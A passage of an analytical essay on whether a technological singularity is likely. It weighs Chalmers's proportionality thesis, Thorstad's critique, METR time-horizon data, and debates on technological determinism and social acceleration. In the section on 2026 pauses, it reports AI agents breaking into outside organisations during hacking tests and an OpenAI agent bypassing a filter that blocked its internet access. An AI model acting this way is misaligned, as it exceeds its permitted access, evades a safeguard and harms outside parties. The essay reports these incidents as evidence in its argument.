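The corresponding assumption for the intelligence explosion is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

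The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection in a symposium on Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered that his argument already sets a minimum size for each step. That minimum makes the argument valid but leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

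Chalmers also reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers at every kind of teaching, including the training of teachers, so it could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit what any teacher can achieve. The analogy is imperfect because machine designers can change the hardware as well as the training. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion will occur.

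Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between humans and machines. Chalmers replied that the argument requires only an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He gives programming as an example of such an ability. If better programs write still better programs, programming ability could explode, but science or diplomacy would change only as far as they depend on programming.

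### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. His target is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

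- **Diminishing returns:** researchers find the easy ideas first, as an angler catches the careless fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one.
- **Bottlenecks:** if nine-tenths of a computation can be made instantaneous but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole runs only ten times faster.
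- **Physical limits:** chips already contain parts only about ten atoms wide, and further progress runs into heat, the cost of factories and the laws of physics.
- **Weak returns to computing power:** exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

Thorstad argues that artificial researchers cannot escape diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. But the chip industry's record shows that returns can diminish without stopping an explosion. In the previous section's equation for that record, technology A has a growth rate of θS / A^b, where S is the number of researchers and b reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If machines do the research, S grows with A. Let S rise in proportion to A^a. The equation becomes

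(dA/dt)/A = θA^(a−b)

Growth accelerates if a is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal and slows if a is smaller. For chips, b was about 0.2. If chips twice as good let a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same number of chips, then a is 1, and each doubling takes 43 per cent less time than the one before, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The artificial researchers don't have to become cleverer. Solomonoff described this possibility too, and Chalmers mentions it as a "population explosion".

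This calculation favours the explosion in two ways. Twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Research productivity in the economy as a whole has also fallen much further relative to the progress achieved, so b is far above 0.2 there. An explosion therefore depends on whether the supply of research would grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

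Mining, factory building and power generation are bottlenecks because they take time, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software is less constrained by these bottlenecks, since a company can install a better algorithm on the machines it already has, but testing new algorithms still takes computing time.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) identifies another possible bottleneck. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when trained on something new, so a system cannot simply keep adding to its knowledge. Mixing old examples into the new training avoids this, but takes more computation as the amount to remember grows. This would slow a machine that had to rewrite itself, but Good's and Chalmers's arguments require only a machine that can design a successor, and developers already train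 new models from scratch.

Physical limits on intelligence would prevent a singularity only if they were close to the human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans near them.

Thorstad's evidence for weak returns depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points makes a player about ten times as likely to win as to lose, leaving draws aside, and a lead of 800 points makes a win about 100 times as likely as a loss. If a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that rescaling the measure of intelligence can turn a successful argument for an explosion into a failed one. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had done so.

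Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the positive case for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, because some contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work.

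Thorstad found a similar weakness in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows is the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, growth is hyperbolic. To argue that difficulty would fall, Bostrom assumed that computers had kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Correcting this assumption removes Bostrom's evidence, but does not show how difficult AI research will be once machines do it.

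### METR's time horizon

A year after Thorstad's article, the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a measure that does show exponential growth. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the organisation calculates it:

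1. METR collects about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled people complete the tasks against the clock. Where nobody has done so successfully, a researcher estimates the time.
3. Each model attempts each task, typically eight times, and either passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task.

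The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50 per cent time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallow curve makes it much shorter. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of almost 12 hours in March 2026, but its 80 per cent horizon was only a little over an hour.

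The difference between an 80 and a 50 per cent success rate matters for the loop. If a research project needs ten successful steps in a row, a model with an 80 per cent chance at each step completes it about one time in nine. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, the model completes it about once in a thousand attempts. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better.

A 12-hour horizon describes performance on self-contained tasks with a definite pass mark. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can replace an employee for a day and a half.

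In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with more tasks. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the yearly growth they imply.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

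The doubling time has become shorter, as it would in hyperbolic growth, but part of the change came from the choice of tasks. METR's new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, by 55 per cent. These revisions made progress across the same models appear faster, and METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend.

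A shorter doubling time could also have a temporary cause. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A developer can raise that share from almost nothing to a large part of the budget only once.

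### From five hours to seventy or sixteen hundred

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. By November 2027, that horizon would grow to about 1,600 hours, or more than nine months of full-time work, if it doubled every 89 days, but only to about 70 hours, or less than two weeks, if it doubled every 196 days. This 23-fold difference matters much more than METR's error range for the starting value, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

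In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. If a three-month project takes 500 hours, AI would reach tasks of that length in mid-2027 at METR's faster rate and in mid-2029 at the slower one.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an unnecessary term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut to the starting value alone would lower the two forecasts to about 1,300 and 56 hours. The mistake had also tended to make weak models look worse, so the correction flattens the trend a little.

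Estimates for the best models depend on surprisingly small choices. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its scores had risen, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gave a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon is kept at 320 minutes, progress over the roughly ten weeks between the two models implies a doubling time of about two months with all tasks and more than five months with only the private ones.

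Most of this second gap comes from a few AI research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores genuine.

The test has few long tasks. None is longer than 30 hours, and people had completed only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours under timed conditions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. These tests therefore could not confirm either the 70-hour or the 1,600-hour figure.

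But the slower rate looks too low for 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher already considered forecasts made a month earlier much too conservative. The researcher calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would put the best model somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to that level in the spring.

### How much AI research machines do

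The time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, but the loop depends on what AI contributes to developing its successors. Most of the information about that comes from the companies that build the models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". By this measure, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

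If the index is accurate, the change is remarkable, but a share cannot keep growing at this rate because it stops at 100 per cent. The share also does not measure how much faster the research went. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would run about 1.35 times as fast, by the rule that Thorstad uses for bottlenecks. Doubling the pace would require half the work to take no time. The true gain would be larger if Claude also sped up work that people led, and smaller if some of the work it led was work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

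METR's results come from an outside organisation, but they concern performance on chosen tasks. Neither source measures how much AI's own work speeds up the development of the next generation of AI.

### A fast trend and a self-sustaining one

Machines can speed up AI research without starting an explosion. Suppose that a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of 4 per cent, which produces another of 1.6 per cent, and so on. The gains total about 17 per cent, and then improvement stops until people add something new. If the first 10 per cent led to another 10, the process would keep itself going, and if it led to 12, each round would be larger than the last.

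A chart of time horizons looks much the same in all three cases because developers keep adding researchers and computing power from outside the loop. If these additions grew fast enough, the horizon could double every 89 days for years even with weak feedback, just as the number of transistors doubled every two years while the industry expanded.

To separate the contribution of machines from that of outside resources, a forecaster has to know how much human work and computing went into each doubling. If that amount fell steadily, machines would be supplying a growing part of the progress. The test would be clearer if the outside resources levelled off. Progress would then slow within a few generations of models if the feedback were weak, but continue at the same rate or faster if it were self-sustaining.

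A company could also test the feedback without waiting for its budget to level off. It could give two similar teams the same computing power and research problems, but let one use its newest model and restrict the other to a model from the year before. The difference in their results would show how much one year of progress in AI adds to the next. The experiment would have to run long enough to include training new models, since a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait as long for its experiments to finish.

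## Whether faster technology must transform society

A self-sustaining loop in AI research would at first happen inside a few companies. Step 5 of the trajectory argument is the claim that technical change on this scale would transform society as a whole, and that society could not stop it. Growth curves cannot establish either part. The price of a pocket calculator fell from more than $200 to less than $10 during the 1970s, which had little effect beyond ruining the makers of slide rules, while two atomic bombs permanently changed how states deal with each other.

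### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate about it to Karl Marx, who linked the hand-mill to the feudal lord and the steam-mill to the industrial capitalist.

The view that technology drives social change has a strong and a weak version. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the strong one as the belief that technical development follows an internal logic and dictates social change. The weak one accepts that society also influences technology, but gives technical momentum more weight. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that defenders of the strong version have to show that every pattern of social life depends on its technical base, and that no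 other source of social change matters as much as new technology. Winner also described a milder process, in which people adapt their laws and habits to a large technical system until they can no longer easily do without it.

Strong determinism holds that technology dictates social change, whereas the strong version of the singularity concerns how certain the event is. A strong determinist could still expect AI to stall. Vinge expected that if a singularity was feasible, competition would make it unstoppable, but he did not claim that technology has a logic of its own.

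Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, observed in 2008 that determinism survives in practice although most of her colleagues reject it. In "Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism", she separated four forms:

- **Justificatory:** managers and politicians defend a decision, such as cutting jobs, by saying that technology leaves them no choice.
- **Descriptive:** scholars find determinism in what other people believe, but reject it as an explanation.
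- **Methodological:** researchers start from the technologies available to a society when they try to explain it.
- **Normative:** technology has grown so large and complex that it has escaped political control.

Only the last form describes a condition that could make step 5 true, and people might be able to reverse that condition. The justificatory form can be effective even when false, because voters who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to debate it. Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to see some technologies as obligatory, and extended the analysis to "permissionless innovation", the principle that inventors should not need approval before trying something new.

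### How the bicycle got its shape

The main rival to determinism is the social construction of technology, the view that social groups shape which technologies engineers build and what those technologies become. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker introduced it with the history of the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they objected to the usual account, in which each model leads to a better one until the modern bicycle appears.

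In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider one wheel circumference, or about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. A bigger wheel made the bicycle faster but gave the rider farther to fall. A chain drive removes the need for a big wheel, because with a gear ratio of just over two, a 70-centimetre wheel covers the same distance per turn of the pedals.

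Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 failed commercially, although its rear chain drive and relatively low front wheel make it look in hindsight like the ancestor of every later bicycle. Manufacturers meanwhile sold several modified high-wheelers, including the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. People at the time saw these as serious competitors, though the usual account dismisses them as oddities.

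To explain why some designs survived, Pinch and Bijker looked for the "relevant social groups", people who see the same meaning in a machine. They asked what problems each group had with it, because a feature is a problem only if some group experiences it as one. The riders of the Ordinary were young men "of means and nerve", who used it mainly for sport, and its danger was part of the appeal. Women were expected to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Even opponents of cycling formed a relevant group, and some threw stones or pushed sticks into the wheels.

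These groups wanted incompatible things, above all speed and safety, and better engineering was only one way to settle a conflict. Courts could decide a patent dispute, for example, and if people came to accept women in trousers, bicycles would not need to accommodate skirts.

Pinch and Bijker say that a dispute reaches closure when the relevant groups consider the problem solved, whether or not it is. The makers of the Facile bicycle sought closure by advertising "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the rider still sat dangerously high and far forward. The air tyre reached closure in a different way. The table shows how people first saw the tyre.

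| Group | First view of the air tyre |
|---|---|
| John Dunlop and other supporters | A cure for vibration |
| Most engineers | A monstrosity in theory and practice |
| The general public | An ugly and comical accessory |
| Sporting riders of high-wheelers | A solution to a problem they did not have |

When a racing bicycle with air tyres first came onto the track, spectators laughed, but they stopped when it outpaced every rival. Soon handicappers had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and every serious racer was using air tyres. The tyres were meant to cure vibration, but sportsmen and the public accepted them because they made bicycles faster. By 1898, after nineteen years of competing designs, people took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

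Pinch and Bijker point out that racing did not have to be the test. Cyclists could have cared more about comfort, and speed on a track may be a poor guide to speed on a bad road. On the social construction view, as Klein and Kleinman summarise it in *The Social Construction of Technology*, technical facts leave room for several designs, so the final one could have been different.

But the race also gives determinists some support. Once racers had accepted speed as the test, a racer who disliked air tyres had to fit them or lose, because the tyre's physical properties decided the result and no group's interpretation could change it.

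Pinch and Bijker said less about why these groups existed and had the influence they did. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* criticises them for describing the groups in too little detail and for leaving the wider social context until last. Pinch and Bijker's case also concerns the form of one machine over two decades. It shows that the bicycle could have looked different, but not that industrial countries could have done without cheap, fast personal transport.

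### Whose singularity, and which AI

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, applied the constructivist approach to AI. Technology companies promise greater efficiency and freedom, while films show people living under machines or authoritarian experts. Davis argues that both pictures share the same determinism, because they treat general AI as inevitable and as developing independently of anyone's interests. He asks instead who is building it and what they want.

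Davis argues that general AI helps to make the business corporation the highest authority in society. The companies that develop it also own the search engines, phones and platforms that people need for work and social life. Profits from AI could pay for projects beyond the reach of any government, such as artificial islands in international waters. He also argues that executives who hope to merge with machines want to keep their wealth and power forever instead of leaving them to the next generation.

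Davis identifies a real assumption. A company that promises abundance and a novelist who imagines enslavement can both leave out the legislators, customers and engineers who might choose something else. But Davis allows for exceptions, and not everyone who expects terrible results from AI is a determinist. Many campaigners describe a catastrophe because they want people to prevent it.

Davis's account of motives is less convincing. He defines the singularity as the complete merger of human minds with computers, which is close to Kurzweil's meaning, so his argument about immortality does not apply to Good's ultraintelligent machine. A builder's motive also does not determine whether a machine works or what it does. In 2021, Davis could say that AI systems did nothing without human operation. Models can now finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which makes his question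 about who controls them more pressing but weakens his case that general AI is a distant speculation.

In *After Man?* (2017), the criminologist Mareile Kaufmann objected that people speak of one AI, one digital technology and one singularity, as if a single force were taking over society. In practice, organisations use these systems for different purposes, and their choices influence the results. Her example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to suggest where officers should patrol. In her interviews, police officers and programmers described deciding which data to collect, how to enter them and how to present the output. The software then influenced where the police sent people, so humans and machines shaped the result together.

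Where a city sends its police can depend on which data people choose for a program, and faster computing does not determine that choice. Suppose two districts have 100 drug offences each, but the police patrol one more heavily and record 60 offences there and 40 in the other. A program that learns from these records will recommend heavier patrols in the district that was already patrolled more, where officers will again find more offences. If the program instead uses burglaries reported by victims, it may send officers elsewhere.

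Kaufmann wrote in 2017, before developers sold one general-purpose model for thousands of uses. There is now more reason to speak of AI as a single thing, because a fault in such a model can appear in many workplaces at once. But a school, a hospital and an army that buy the same model still let it do different things. Someone who claims that AI will transform "society" therefore has to say which institutions will change and how.

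### What competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave determinists their best reply in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" dismissively, and treated it as a family of claims that emphasise technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society. Whether such a claim is true depends partly on scale. A historian who studies one factory for five years will see managers, workers and engineers making choices, while one who compares civilisations over 500 years may see nearly all of them arrive at similar weapons and industries.

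Dafoe called his explanation for this convergence military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete for territory, trade and survival. Those that choose technologies and institutions that increase their power conquer the rest, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. After enough time, most surviving societies use the powerful technologies, even if hardly anyone wanted them.

Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had proposed a similar mechanism to repair Marx's theory of history. He argued that because cultures and states come into conflict, those with more advanced technology are more likely to survive.

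Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries and could do so while no stronger power objected. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships entered Edo Bay and demanded access to Japanese ports. Fifteen years later a new government took power and quickly built railways, factories and a conscript army. Many Japanese had strong views about what kind of society they wanted, but foreign military power limited their choices.

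Selection of this kind does not require anyone to change their mind. Suppose that companies with a tenth of an industry's capital adopt a technology, and that their capital grows by a factor 5 per cent larger each year than everyone else's. The ratio of their capital to the rest starts at 1 to 9 and rises by 5 per cent a year:

ratio after t years = (1/9) × 1.05^t

The adopters own half the industry after 45 years, even though no rival has switched. With an advantage of 20 per cent a year, they own half after 12 years. Most rivals would copy them long before then.

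The mechanism can fail if a tax, a ban or a boycott removes the 5 per cent advantage. The ratio then stops rising, and it falls if the measure leaves adopters worse off than non-adopters. Supersonic flight shows both the mechanism and its failure. Air forces have flown supersonic fighters since the 1950s because a slower aircraft could lose a battle. But the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because people on the ground objected to the sonic booms, and this closed many of the routes on which Concorde might have made money. A government could restrict airlines in this way because, unlike enemy air forces, they had to follow its rules.

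Governments have sometimes restrained military competition too, with mixed results. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. The treaty worked best for states that had little use for such weapons or trusted their rivals to comply.

Selection is also unreliable when there are few competitors. In a market with 10,000 firms, good and bad luck largely cancel out and a small advantage decides the long-run result. With five AI companies or two leading states, one accident, lawsuit or election can matter more than a modest technical lead. Dafoe's mechanism therefore explains well why most states have steel and electricity, but it is less useful for predicting whether a particular AI company will release a particular model next year.

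Jedlička describes an alternative image from the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that inventors open and people choose whether to go through. Dafoe's argument explains why that choice may not feel free. If a rival gains a military advantage by adopting a technology, others can still refuse it, but refusing becomes much more dangerous.

This supports only part of step 5. Competition explains why people might be unable to refuse a powerful technology, but it does not make the technology powerful. It also does not imply that what follows will be unpredictable. If competition pushes every state towards the same institutions, the long-run result could be easier to predict.

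### From invention to use

Even when nobody opposes a technology, people need time to put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this the basis of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separated four processes that run at different speeds:

1. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns the methods into products.
3. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a product.
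4. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through society.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI's effects will arrive over decades and that people can remain in control of it. Normal technologies can still be important, and the paper counts electricity and the internet among them. Its main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and retrained their staff, which took about forty years.

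A constant delay postpones a transformation without slowing it. If a technology's capability grows as A₀e^(gt) and people always start using each advance L years late, the capability in use grows as A₀e^(g(t−L)), which has the same growth rate g. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a limit on the rate of change as well as a delay. They propose that organisations can alter their rules, training and layout only so quickly, and that in medicine or driving they also have to gather evidence of safety. If capability doubled every year but organisations could make use of only 20 per cent more each year, then after ten years capability would be about 1,000 times higher and the capability in use about six times higher.

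*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that the history of the electric motor was a poor guide because employees had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. It also argued that AI could improve itself through research long before hospitals or factories had adopted it. An AI company already has the machines, the data and the motive, and it can change its own procedures without asking anyone else. Diffusion through the economy therefore limits how fast society changes but does little to limit the loop in step 4.

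A sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the delay. Factory owners had to work out how to reorganise around the electric motor, whereas an AI system could draw up the new layout and train the staff. This would help most where a lack of expertise causes the delay, and less where people disagree, as when a union opposes a new rota, or where a regulator wants five years of patients' results.

Some technologies can transform politics without being widely adopted, as the atomic bomb did. If one government used AI to break its rivals' codes or disable their power grids, the effect would not depend on how many ordinary firms used AI. The argument from slow diffusion is therefore stronger for jobs and productivity than for war and espionage.

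Figures from 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary business fairly well. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If the share keeps rising by about four points every eight months, half of all firms will use AI in just under five years. If adoption follows an S-curve, half will use it in three to four years and 90 per cent in about nine. By comparison, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 2.4-fold in eight months, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 6.7-fold.

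The figures for AI use by firms are a rough measure. A company in which one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI, and managers may not know what their staff use. The comparison with time horizons is also unequal, because a share of firms cannot exceed 100 per cent, while time horizons have no such limit. But a rise of four percentage points in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses change as fast as the models do.

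Programmers adopted AI early, so software shows what happens after adoption. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could account for the first gap. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work on a release and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. If testing, design and coordination take as long as before, the whole job takes

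0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of the old time, so programmers can finish about 30 per cent more releases. The study's figures do not prove that this is the reason. Programmers might also be writing longer programs, or code that nobody needs. The missing downloads have a different explanation in any case, since users have only so much time and more programs compete for it.

Such figures describe AI that assists people. If AI took over the testing and coordination as well, the bottleneck would move or disappear, and releases could rise sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if the gap between code written and software released widened, and their critics' view would gain support if it closed.

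### Promises and pauses in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested the claim that nobody can stop the process. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

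As Dafoe's argument predicts, a company that had chosen restraint gave it up partly because others might not follow. If every company adopted the new condition, at most one could ever pause, because only the leader can have a significant lead. In a close race none would pause, even if they all preferred a slower pace.

However, Anthropic's explanation is also an example of Wyatt's justificatory determinism. A company that wants to continue for commercial reasons has a strong incentive to blame its rivals, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two motives apart. The decision shows that a voluntary promise is weak under competition, but not how companies would behave under a law that applied to all of them.

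In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for means to slow development. In Pinch and Bijker's terms they were a relevant social group that saw a problem in what their employers mostly saw as progress. They were also unusually well placed to press for change, since the companies depend on their skills. Their request shows that some people who build AI do not regard its speed as a fact of nature. It also implies that they did not already have a way to slow development. Only a later change in company practice or law could show that they had any effect.

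The pauses in August are stronger evidence, because the companies stopped some work. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it responded by pausing, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and by delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during the company's own tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

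No law required these pauses, and both companies had strong competitors, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But the pauses were short and covered only part of the work. Even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days would have ended up only about 10 per cent lower than without the pause. Accidents prompted the pauses, and a company has its own reasons to stop when its product attacks other people's computers. Dafoe's theory allows for such pauses, because a system that its owner cannot control may give no competitive advantage.

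OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to block its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

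This pause was the most serious of the year because it had a condition instead of a fixed end date. However, OpenAI still decides when its safeguards are good enough. A company's ability to stop its own training also does not show that a society can stop an industry. A harder test would come if a rival overtook OpenAI during the pause, or if a government ordered a company to stop when its managers wanted to continue.

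## How social theory explains acceleration

Competition can keep a company or a state from slowing down even when its leaders would like to. Some social theorists also use competition to explain why modern life as a whole speeds up, but they treat it as one cause among several. Most of their explanations don't require the process ever to become infinite or incomprehensible. The subject is older than the computer, and the readings in Rosa and Scheuerman's anthology *High-Speed Society* (2009) begin with Henry Adams's law of acceleration, followed by the sociologist Georg Simmel on money and the pace of life.

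### Three kinds of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the most developed theory of social acceleration. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book *Social Acceleration* (2013), he defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. He separates three kinds, according to whether the quantity is kilometres travelled, jobs held in a working life or things done in a day.

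| Kind | What speeds up | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical acceleration | Processes that people deliberately make faster | Transport, communication, production, administration |
| Acceleration of social change | The rate at which habits, relationships and institutions change | Changes of job, partner or political party |
| Acceleration of the pace of life | The number of things people do or experience in a given time | Fast food, speed dating, multitasking |

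Technical acceleration is the easiest kind to measure. For example, a flight of about six hours has replaced a sea voyage of several weeks between Europe and America.

To explain the acceleration of social change, Rosa borrows the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's idea of a "contraction of the present". The present is the period during which people can still rely on past experience to know what to expect. A carpenter whose skills stay useful for 50 years can train once and work until she retires, but if they go out of date every ten years, she has to retrain four times. A single reorganisation of her trade would be social change, but that change would accelerate only if reorganisations came at ever shorter intervals.

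The evidence for this second kind of acceleration is thin. Rosa cites figures from the anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, according to which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the Internet barely four. The radio count starts with radio's invention. If the Internet's count started in 1969, with the first link of its predecessor ARPANET, it would be about 26 years. Rosa himself warns that sociologists have not agreed on what counts as social change, so the claim that it is accelerating is not yet well supported. Job figures do not settle the question either. The median American employee had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 2000 and 3.9 years in 2024, partly because the workforce had aged.

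### Why faster tools leave people short of time

People in rich countries complain of having too little time, even though technical acceleration should slow the pace of life by letting them finish tasks sooner. Rosa argues that this happens because the number of things people do has grown faster than the speed at which they do them.

Suppose an office worker writes ten letters a day at 12 minutes each. Email then cuts the time per message to six minutes.

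| Messages a day | Minutes each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 letters | 12 | 2 hours |
| 10 emails | 6 | 1 hour |
| 20 emails | 6 | 2 hours |
| 40 emails | 6 | 4 hours |

A person who used to spend two hours writing ten letters switches to email, which halves the time each message takes. If she still writes ten messages, she gains an hour, but if she writes 40, she loses two. In general, when people do q times as much and work s times as fast, the time they need is multiplied by q/s. If the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year and the speed by 3 per cent, the time needed doubles in about 36 years, even though each task then takes only about a third as long. Email makes it possible to write more messages but does not force anyone to do so.

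Studies of housework and travel offer some support. In a 1975 survey of 2,406 Americans, dishwasher owners spent one minute more at home each day than non-owners, and washing machine owners spent four minutes more. The differences are tiny, and the owners may have had bigger families, but the machines had not freed much time. Car owners also seem to travel farther or more often instead of spending less time on the road.

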